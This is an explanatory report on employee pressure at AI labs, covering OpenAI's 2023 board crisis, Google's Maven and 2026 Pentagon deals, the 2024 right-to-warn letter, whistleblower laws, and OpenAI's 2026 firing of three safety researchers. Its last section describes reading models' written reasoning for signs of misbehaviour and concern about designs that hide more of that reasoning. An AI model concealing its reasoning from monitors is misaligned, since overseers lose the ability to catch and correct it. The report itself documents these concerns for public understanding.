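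Nadella also had influence over the settlement. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reports that he and Scott discussed possible directors with Altman by text message and objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he opposed her and another candidate because of their links to Microsoft's competitors. He also said that the board could have ignored his advice and that Altman had started the discussion. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Summers was too risky a choice, but Summers joined the board anyway.

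The order of events suggests that Microsoft could not have brought Altman back without OpenAI's staff. Nadella and other investors spent the weekend trying to get him reinstated, and the directors responded by appointing Shear. The directors held out even after Nadella announced his offer on Sunday night, and gave in only after almost the entire staff had threatened to accept it. The offer would have meant little if only Altman and a few friends had taken it, and Nadella called it "definitely not my preferred thing".

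Staff unity would probably have been powerful even without Microsoft's offer to hire them, since rivals were eager to recruit OpenAI's researchers. But 700 people cannot easily find jobs together in a few days, and a scattered staff would have threatened the directors' mission less. The best explanation is that the offer turned many possible resignations into a single threat to move the lab out of the charity's control. Equity helped unite the staff behind that threat, and the board's silence gave them little reason to resist it.

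### What the board could have done differently

The directors could have tested their evidence before acting. In his memo, Sutskever suggested people they might talk to, such as Bob McGrew, a senior research executive, but Sutskever knew of no follow-up. Interviews would have increased the risk that Altman would find out and organise against them. The directors took that risk seriously, but their secrecy left them with almost no allies once the dismissal became public.

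The directors most needed Murati's support. She knew the evidence, the staff respected her, and they had chosen her to run the company. Yet they gave her less than a day's notice and apparently did not secure her agreement to defend the decision. If she had told employees on Friday that she had raised some of the concerns herself, some of them might have waited before taking sides. If she had refused to defend the decision, the directors would have learned before the dismissal that their plan was unlikely to work.

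Waiting a few weeks for the share sale to close would have removed one source of pressure, and Sutskever had already waited a year. But the directors would then have let investors buy shares at an $86 billion valuation while secretly planning to remove the chief executive, and those investors might have sued. A public promise to support the sale under any chief executive would have been more honest, though it could not have forced Thrive to pay.

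The directors could instead have started with an investigation by hiring outside lawyers, explaining in general terms what the lawyers would examine, and asking Altman to step aside until they finished. He might have refused, and his supporters might still have revolted. But the directors would have been asking employees to wait for the facts, which is easier to accept than a final decision without any. OpenAI did eventually hold an investigation, after Altman had returned to his job.

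### What changed in OpenAI's governance

The settlement changed the board's membership much more than its legal powers. D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat, but the charity still controlled the company, and its directors could still dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft, which had learned of the dismissal minutes before Altman did, gained a non-voting observer at board meetings. It gave up that position in July 2024, when competition regulators were scrutinizing its relationship with OpenAI.

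Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after the lawyers had finished. Three new directors also joined: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former president of Sony Corporation of America; and Fidji Simo, who then ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Nadella had suggested Desmond-Hellmann in the November text messages. OpenAI also adopted new governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline.

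OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 was a separate decision, made mainly so the company could raise more money. It needed Microsoft's consent because of rights Microsoft had held since 2019, not because of anything the staff won in 2023. The employees who forced out most of the board gained no vote on the new directors and no right to be told why if the board dismissed a chief executive again.

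## Why did protest stop Project Maven but not the 2026 Pentagon contract?

OpenAI's staff got the leader they wanted in 2023. Google's staff have twice tried to limit what their company does for the American military. In 2018 they got Google to give up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, but in 2026 they failed to stop a much broader agreement, even though leading AI researchers had become far more expensive to replace.

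### How Google's staff ended Project Maven

The US military had about 1,100 drones, which produced vast amounts of footage for analysts to review. Google's software labelled objects in the footage as cars, buildings or people, the Gizmodo reporter Kate Conger told PBS News Hour. The Pentagon wanted to find targets faster, including for air strikes against the Islamic State group. The software did not decide whom to strike, but some employees feared that later systems would do so without a person involved. Others objected to any work for the military.

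Google won the 18-month contract in September 2017 through another company, ECS Federal, and tried to keep its own role secret. Executives told staff the deal was worth only $9 million, though Conger recalled early figures of around $15 million. Either sum was small for Google, but The Intercept reported that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, drew her colleagues' attention to Project Maven in an internal blog post, according to AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*. Gizmodo and The Intercept made the project public in March 2018. In April about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to end Google's involvement, according to Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018). Belfield's lower figure of 3,000 probably comes from an earlier count. About a dozen employees resigned, and more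 than 1,000 academics signed their own petition.

On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would not renew the contract. Six days later Google published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms.

Internal emails help explain why Google gave in. Conger said that when executives took on the project, they discussed how the public would see it much more than whether it was right. The protest threatened the public image they already worried about, and they could end it by giving up a contract that earned Google very little.

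### What the protest did not win

Employees had asked Google to cancel the contract, but Google kept working on it until it expired in March 2019, nine months after Greene's announcement.

Even then, Google kept some ties to the military. In early 2019 Kent Walker, a senior vice-president, told staff that another company would take over the Maven work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service. The Intercept reported that Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement. Walker added that Google was still exploring military work in areas such as cybersecurity, training and health care. The 2018 principles allowed this because they ruled out certain uses of AI but did not rule out the military as a customer.

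The Pentagon kept its software because Palantir took over Maven, as the replacement argument would predict. Palantir's Maven system now helps military staff identify possible targets. It later became the Pentagon's route to Anthropic's models in classified settings, according to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*.

The protest had more effect on Google itself. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it made the company wary of defence projects in general. That caution was probably worth more to the protesters than ending one small contract, but it lasted only as long as Google's leaders wanted it to.

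### Project Nimbus and the end of the weapons pledge

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google maintained that the project was not intended for sensitive weapons or intelligence work, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Lovely cites a Washington Post report that Google gave the Israeli military more access to its AI tools from the early days of the war in Gaza.

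Google fired about 50 people in 2024 after some employees held sit-ins to protest Nimbus. The company said everyone it fired had taken part in disruption inside its buildings. Sit-ins gave Google an easier reason to fire people than a letter would have, but the firings still showed other employees that they could lose their jobs for protesting.

The firings also publicised the Nimbus contract. Sofia Liguori, who worked on electricity grids at Google DeepMind in London, first heard of it because of the firings, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. She later became an organiser.

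Google removed the weapons pledge from its AI principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, co-wrote a blog post justifying the change by citing global competition for AI leadership. The reversal was especially sharp for DeepMind, which, according to Lovely, had sold itself to Google in 2014 on the condition that nobody would use its technology for military purposes. Hassabis denied that he had compromised to keep pursuing advanced AI. He told *TIME* that the world had become more uncertain and that the success of democratic values was no longer assured.

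The pledge had given protesters a rule to cite. Without it, employees who opposed a weapons project had to persuade Google to adopt a limit, rather than just keep one it had published. The remaining principles mentioned human oversight and international law, but those phrases leave much more room for argument.

Google was also rebuilding its military business. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which gave all defence personnel access to Google's Gemini models for unclassified work, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026).

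### Anthropic refuses, and staff at rival labs support it

The Pentagon then pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose, which would include some uses that many researchers oppose. Legal experts told Nolan that American agencies can legally buy people's data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which could amount to mass surveillance.

Anthropic demanded contractual guarantees that the military would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In a leaked memo quoted by Lovely, Dario Amodei told employees that near the end of the talks, the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase about the analysis of data acquired in bulk. That phrase covered the surveillance Anthropic was most worried about. The talks collapsed in February 2026.

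President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded by declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk. The label lets the government forbid its contractors to use a company's products, and Lovely writes that officials had previously applied it only to firms tied to American adversaries. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts:

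- **California:** In August a federal judge found that one designation was unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported.
- **Washington, DC:** In September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but found them irrelevant. It was enough that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse some of its tasks.

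Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case. The government opposed that request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

Employees of Google and OpenAI sided with Anthropic in an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". It urged their leaders to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. Lovely later counted nearly 1,000 from Google and over 100 from OpenAI.

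The letter was an attempt to overcome the weakness of one company's refusal by organising staff at two. The signatories argued, as quoted in Reece (2026), that the Pentagon was using each company's fear that the other would give in, and that this tactic worked only if nobody knew where the others stood. Publishing the names could reassure employees that they had allies, but it could not bind their employers. The signatories also said what they hoped leaders would do, without threatening a walkout.

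If OpenAI had about 4,500 employees at the time, just over 2% signed, compared with the 97% who signed the letter supporting Altman in November 2023. Unlike Altman's supporters, these signatories were asking managers to turn down a powerful customer and did not stand to gain financially.

A separate group of more than 100 Google AI employees wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same two limits on Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. Dean had already publicly criticised mass surveillance. In March, employees of rival labs, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic (Fortune, 2026).

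### OpenAI signs and then revises its terms

OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, but it signed its own agreement with the Pentagon before the end of February. Employees objected, some customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics, resigned. Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

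Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thought OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use the company's models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. But he warned that OpenAI had published only part of the contract, and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

The backlash led OpenAI to revise its terms but not to abandon the agreement. Customers and the press were also putting pressure on the company, so the revisions cannot be credited to employees alone. OpenAI had said from the start that it would keep full control of the safety systems around its models, so that protection was not a concession to protesters.

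### Google signs despite a letter from its staff

Google's employees knew that their company was negotiating too. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways to oversee the military's use of Gemini. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner recounts that he sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, and that nothing came of it. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign.

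On 27 April more than 600 Google employees wrote to Pichai. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that they included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents. The February letter had opposed only two uses of AI, but this one opposed all classified work. Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026) quotes the letter's reasoning that Google could not stop misuse it could not see. The wider demand was more logical but probably harder to support, since an employee who opposed autonomous weapons might not have minded Gemini summarising secret documents.

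Google signed on the same day. The agreement extended an existing contract to classified networks and allowed use for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. It stated that Gemini was not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gave Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, and Google agreed to adjust its safety filters if the government asked.

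Bullock said that the wording about intended uses had no legal force. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, said that "appropriate human oversight" would not necessarily require a person to approve each strike. These lawyers were commenting on reported extracts, so other clauses could change their conclusions. Google told staff that it was proud to work with the US military. On 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

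Some employees then left. A Google director resigned in June, according to *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026). Turner left the same month, and the researcher Andreas Kirsch followed in October, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Liguori had used sick leave and holiday to stop work for a while, starting the day after Google announced the agreement, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She resigned in October over the agreement and Nimbus. Dean also left Google that summer, but Turner notes that no public information connects Dean's departure to the Pentagon.

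### How 2018 and 2026 differed

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google staff who signed | About 4,000, or nearly 5% | About 600 on the day and 1,000 a week later, or 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Resignations | About a dozen before the decision | At least four in public, all after Google signed |
| Contract value | $9 million to $15 million, with hopes of $250 million a year | Up to $200 million |
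| Rivals | IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had competed for the work | OpenAI and xAI had already signed |
| Government pressure | No reported penalty for refusing | The government had just punished Anthropic |
| Job security | Strong demand for technology workers | Layoffs across the industry |
| Internal forums | Active mailing lists and a company social network | Google had closed the network and many of the lists |

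The percentages are approximate and assume that Alphabet, Google's parent, had about 85,000 employees in spring 2018 and about 190,000 at the start of 2026. To match the share of employees who opposed Maven, the 2026 organisers would have needed about 9,000 signatures.

### Differences that explain little

The money involved cannot explain why Google refused to give way in 2026. The new agreement was reportedly worth $200 million in total, which was less than Google had hoped to earn from Maven in one good year and, by then, less than 0.1% of its annual revenue. Future business may have mattered, since either contract might have led to larger ones and the Pentagon's AI budget had reached $13.4 billion by 2026, but Google had also hoped for future business in 2018 and gave it up.

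Rivals were willing to do the work both times. Google could have argued in 2018 that Amazon or Microsoft would replace it, but it gave in to its staff anyway. By the time Google signed in 2026, two other frontier labs had already done so. This made signing less embarrassing and left researchers who objected with fewer labs to move to, although Anthropic was still an attractive alternative.

Layoffs probably discouraged some people from signing. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, told the journalist Beatrice Nolan that cost-cutting had weakened employees' influence and that companies hoped AI might replace engineers. A DeepMind employee told the BBC, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), that people early in their careers could replace those who left. But many signatories worked at DeepMind, and demand for leading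 AI researchers had risen since 2018, so layoffs can hardly explain why Google ignored the people who signed.

The 2026 resignations came too late to affect whether Google signed. They were also spread over several months, so Google never lost a large group at once. If the same people had threatened to resign beforehand, managers might have been more worried. Liguori came to think that petitions had not been enough and that staff should have gone on strike.

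### Differences that mattered

Google closed its internal forums, which made a large protest harder to organise. Laura Nolan said the company began to restrict internal communication after Maven. A DeepMind researcher told her that some colleagues had not heard of the April letter, because Google had never clearly told staff about the negotiations. In Granovetter's threshold model, people join a protest once enough others have, so staff who did not know about the letter could not be influenced by its signatures.

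Employees also had reasons to keep quiet. Liguori told the BBC that people at Google feared retaliation and felt watched. Google replied that it had safe channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation. The 2024 firings must have made those assurances harder to believe.

Poor communication was only part of the problem, since newspapers had covered the dispute for two months and the February letter had reached nearly 1,000 Google employees. Poor communication explains why the protest was small better than it explains why Google ignored it, because Google might have signed the contract even if 9,000 people had objected.

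The technology had also changed, and employees had lost most of their power to block a military project by declining to work on it. Maven needed engineers to build software for drone footage, so employees could obstruct it by refusing, and some did. Gemini was a general-purpose model that Google was already building for other customers. A researcher who improved its reasoning for them could also be improving it for the Pentagon, and could avoid this only by stopping all work on Gemini. Employees may still have some power where the Pentagon needs special help, such as setting up Gemini on classified networks or adjusting its safety filters.

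Google can still turn down projects that are plainly about weapons. In February 2026, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. But withdrawing from a contest was much less confrontational than rejecting the terms the Pentagon wanted from every major AI company.

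The biggest external change was that rejecting those terms had become riskier. Google lost a small contract and some goodwill when it gave up Maven. By the time it considered the classified agreement, it had just seen the government try to drive Anthropic out of military supply chains. Google had more to lose from similar treatment, because it sells cloud services to many companies that might also work for the Pentagon. It did not say publicly that fear of punishment had influenced it, but its leaders can hardly have ignored what happened to Anthropic.

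Fear of punishment cannot be the whole explanation either, because Google dropped its weapons pledge a year before the government punished Anthropic, and Gemini was already running on the Pentagon's unclassified platform. In 2018 Google's leaders were unsure how much military work they wanted, and the protest helped them decide against it. By 2026 they had decided in favour, so employees were asking them to abandon an established strategy.

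The best explanation is that Google's leaders had changed their minds about selling AI to the military, and the threat of punishment made them reluctant to reject the Pentagon's terms. It was also easier for Google to go ahead because the protest was smaller and the technology was general-purpose. Two protests at one company are too few to measure how much each factor contributed, and nobody outside Google knows how its leaders weighed them.

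OpenAI faced the same government in the same year, and its leaders also signed, which suggests that staff had little chance of stopping an agreement once the Pentagon was punishing refusal. But OpenAI's leaders reopened the terms after a public backlash. Google's agreement attracted less attention, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, judged it "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. Google's staff might therefore have won better terms if customers had joined their protest, or if managers had taken up something like Turner's proposal before signing.

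## What did the 2024 right-to-warn letter change?

Google's staff tried to control which customers their employer served. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and eleven other current and former lab employees made a narrower request, to be free to tell outsiders about dangers they had seen at work. OpenAI had stopped buying its former employees' silence 12 days before the letter came out, because a journalist had exposed the practice, though the letter often gets credit for the change.

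### How OpenAI tied equity to silence

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. It asked departing employees to sign a release containing a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Signatories could not reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the agreement, could lose units they had already earned.

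Unvested equity discourages people from leaving, but it gives a company no leverage over them once they have gone. OpenAI kept leverage over former employees by threatening their vested equity. It could also exclude them from tender offers.

Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as its systems approached human abilities. He refused to sign and risked nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He estimated that this was about 85% of his family's wealth. His refusal also mattered to others, because someone who had signed could not safely explain the terms to a reporter.

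Kelsey Piper of Vox published the terms on 17 May 2024. Altman responded the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel equity units. The documents showed that the threat was not confined to the exit papers, though his signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause.

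On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed its exit agreement. It released them from their promises not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual, and removed that promise from its standard exit agreement.

### Who signed the letter and what they wanted

The letter appeared on 4 June 2024. Eleven of its 13 signatories had worked at OpenAI, and only five of the 13 were still at the lab they were writing about:

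| Lab | Current employees | Former employees |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4, all anonymous | 7, of whom 2 were anonymous |
| Google DeepMind | 1, Neel Nanda | 1, Ramana Kumar |

SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) listed Anthropic among the signatories' employers, probably because Nanda had worked there. He was the only current employee to give his name, and he said he had nothing to warn about at his current employer or Anthropic. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

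The signatories argued that labs know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have little obligation to share that knowledge and have financial reasons to avoid oversight. Employees could inform the public, but confidentiality agreements stopped them. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. For example, a lab that rushed a safety test in 2024 might have broken no law, so a researcher who revealed it might not have been protected.

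They asked the labs to commit to four principles:

1. **Criticism:** A lab would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
2. **Anonymous reporting:** Staff could take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation through a process whose anonymity they could verify.
3. **Open debate:** Current and former staff could raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, provided that they protected trade secrets.
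4. **Disclosure as a last resort:** A lab would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

As a compromise in the fourth principle, the signatories accepted that staff should try the anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed. Until then, they said, staff should remain free to go to the public.

### Why this was a different kind of pressure

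Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign in November 2023. Only four current employees signed the 2024 letter, and the company did not know who they were. The seven former employees who signed had no work to withhold. In the simple bargaining model, the signatories therefore had almost no power.

The signatories had inside knowledge, and Kokotajlo had shown that he would risk a fortune to be able to share it. Their timing was also good, because Sutskever and Leike had resigned from OpenAI a few weeks earlier. VentureBeat linked the letter to the concern that followed. A public letter puts pressure on a lab through journalists, lawmakers and potential recruits, so the lab can often wait for attention to fade. This letter also revealed no particular incident, so it gave regulators nothing specific to investigate.

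The press exposure probably helped the signatories speak. Hilton had signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2023, and said he did so only to keep his equity. OpenAI released him from it in May 2024, and he signed the letter in June.

### What the labs conceded

No frontier lab appears to have adopted all four principles.

OpenAI had met most of **the first demand** before the letter was published. Anthropic followed in July 2024, when its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms and said that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns. That October, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use such terms in ways that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. McCandlish was answering questions prompted by the OpenAI scandal, so the letter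 may have had little to do with Anthropic's changes.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have made similar public promises. Google and Meta would have struggled to copy OpenAI's threat anyway, because they pay staff in publicly traded shares that employees own outright once vested.

The labs have partly met **the second demand**. OpenAI adopted a whistleblower hotline in March 2024, three months before the letter, and published its policy on raising concerns that October. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, compared seven AI companies in July 2025, OpenAI was the only one that had published its whistleblowing policy in full. Anthropic later published its own. Publishing these policies makes it easier for staff to know their rights and for outsiders to notice if a lab violates them. But employees who use a company hotline generally have to trust the company's promise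 of anonymity, and the signatories wanted anonymity that employees could verify. The labs also do not appear to have agreed on an independent body to receive reports.

Progress on **the third demand** is harder to judge because it concerns culture. In 2026 many lab employees, including the Anthropic staff who endorsed Coxon's warnings, criticised their employers in public and kept their jobs. Curi reports that the labs let their researchers speak quite freely on X, and sees this as a perk for people in very short supply. A perk is less secure than the right the signatories wanted, since a lab can withdraw it when an employee becomes easier to replace.

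The treatment of staff who are easier to replace is more worrying, though also more disputed. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denied, and said her dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. They point out that hardly anyone outside the company could prove it was retaliation, and that her colleagues may form their own views about why she was dismissed.

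No lab appears to have accepted the letter's fourth demand, which was not to retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Labs have an understandable objection, because each employee would have to judge when those processes had failed, and rivals would read whatever she published. But without some such protection, a lab that ignores a serious warning can also keep the public from hearing it.

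### The complaint to the US securities regulator

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets. They alleged that the company's agreements made staff waive their right to whistleblower rewards and get consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing people who want to report possible violations of securities law. A successful whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects in a large case.

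OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and that the company had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action over the complaint. But the whistleblowers also gave their letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, who wrote to Altman about the agreements and later introduced the main federal bill on the subject.

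### Which disclosures the law protects

California passed its law, SB 53, in September 2025. Grassley's bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, had been before Congress since May of that year. The European Union already had a general whistleblower directive and extended it to cover breaches of its AI Act from August 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | Proposed federal act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
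| Who has protection | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants |
| What they can report | Specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk, and breaches of the state's frontier AI law | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law and failures to respond to specific dangers | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act |
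| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers and colleagues who can investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company who can act | The employer or public authorities, and the public in limited cases |
| Main remedies | Court orders and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | Compensation and reversal of retaliation, under national laws |

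SB 53 addresses the signatories' main legal complaint in two ways. It protects someone who reports a sufficiently serious danger even if the lab has broken no other law. It also requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so an employee who reveals that her lab has ignored its framework is reporting an illegal act.

The law is narrow, however. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A concern about an unsuitable product for children would not normally qualify. An engineer whose job does not include managing such risks may have no protection under this part of the law if she discovers a danger by accident. California's general whistleblower law would still cover her if she reported a crime.

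SB 53 makes it easier for an employee to prove retaliation. She has to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, and the lab must then present clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. The law also requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally, which was part of the letter's second demand, and to send regular updates to the person who reported and to senior officers and directors.

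The federal bill would protect many more people. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill covers a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger, as well as breaches of federal law. It offers double back pay, but lab employees earn much of their income in stock, so the value of that remedy could depend heavily on whether a court counted lost equity as pay. Reinstatement might also be worth little to a researcher whose colleagues no longer trusted her with sensitive work.

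Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and it was still pending in early November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats then won both houses of Congress, with a 56–44 majority in the Senate. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Grassley, a Republican, will then be in the minority, but the bill has sponsors in both parties.

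Only the EU's rules resemble the fourth demand. They can protect someone who goes public after the authorities have failed to act in time, or straight away if the public is in imminent danger. But they apply to breaches of EU law, and they probably would not save the job of a researcher at an American company in San Francisco.

British whistleblower law has long protected workers who report dangers to health or safety, even if the danger doesn't involve a crime. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, so the gap the signatories described was mainly American.

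### What did the letter itself cause?

OpenAI had already released its former staff, set up its hotline and created its board committee on safety and security before the letter came out, so the letter did not cause those changes. Kokotajlo's refusal and the press coverage were mostly responsible for ending the threat to vested equity.

The evidence that the letter influenced legislation is stronger but still circumstantial. California lawmakers were already considering whistleblower protections before the letter, as part of SB 1047, a more ambitious AI bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. Grassley took up the issue after receiving the SEC complaint, which concerned OpenAI's contracts rather than the letter's four principles.

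The letter clearly explained why reporting a legal danger might deserve the same protection as reporting an illegal act, and California's law and the federal bill both reflect that reasoning. Two signatories, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, went on to publicly support SB 1047, and Saunders testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2024. The letter probably sped up a change that lawmakers had already begun and gave them credible witnesses, but it is hard to find a protection that clearly would not exist without it.

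### Why OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on making its models safe. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

The dispute grew out of a technical question about reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers can read those steps for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper, co-authored by Wang, arguing that developers should preserve this ability. By the summer of 2026 they were worried about new designs that could let models reason for longer while writing down less.

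The most detailed account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt these designs. Balesni shared a link to it inside OpenAI, and he and some colleagues later wrote a similar proposal. He said he gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the matter. Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, was in contact with Greenblatt because METR had hired Greenblatt to help examine the records.

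On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more capable but revealed less of its reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report confused. Within weeks the company was looking for the source of a leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI called them into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

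### OpenAI's reasons and the researchers' replies

OpenAI told staff that the three researchers had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. On 9 October, OpenAI's research leaders published a longer statement, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026). They wrote that a thorough investigation had found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The company later alleged a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, but did not publish details.

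The researchers say that OpenAI gave them these reasons:

- **Korbak** heard that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- **Balesni** heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied.
- **Wang** heard that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, had opened one sensitive message by mistake and had reported it at once.

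An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal the company had no problem with Wang's access itself, which makes its objection harder to understand. She also said staff lacked approval to use Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

A week later, the three denied in an open letter that they were The Information's source, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also said they had coordinated with directors and senior executives about their outside contacts. Balesni said OpenAI's investigators suspected Greenblatt of the leak. Greenblatt denied it, and METR has since hired him.

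OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the three allegedly mishandled. The company may have good evidence that it can't publish without revealing the same secrets again, and employers often keep personnel matters private. But the researchers say they never received a written explanation, so outsiders have no specific accusation to check. The chats were set to disappear, which may have destroyed evidence of a leak or evidence that there was none. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

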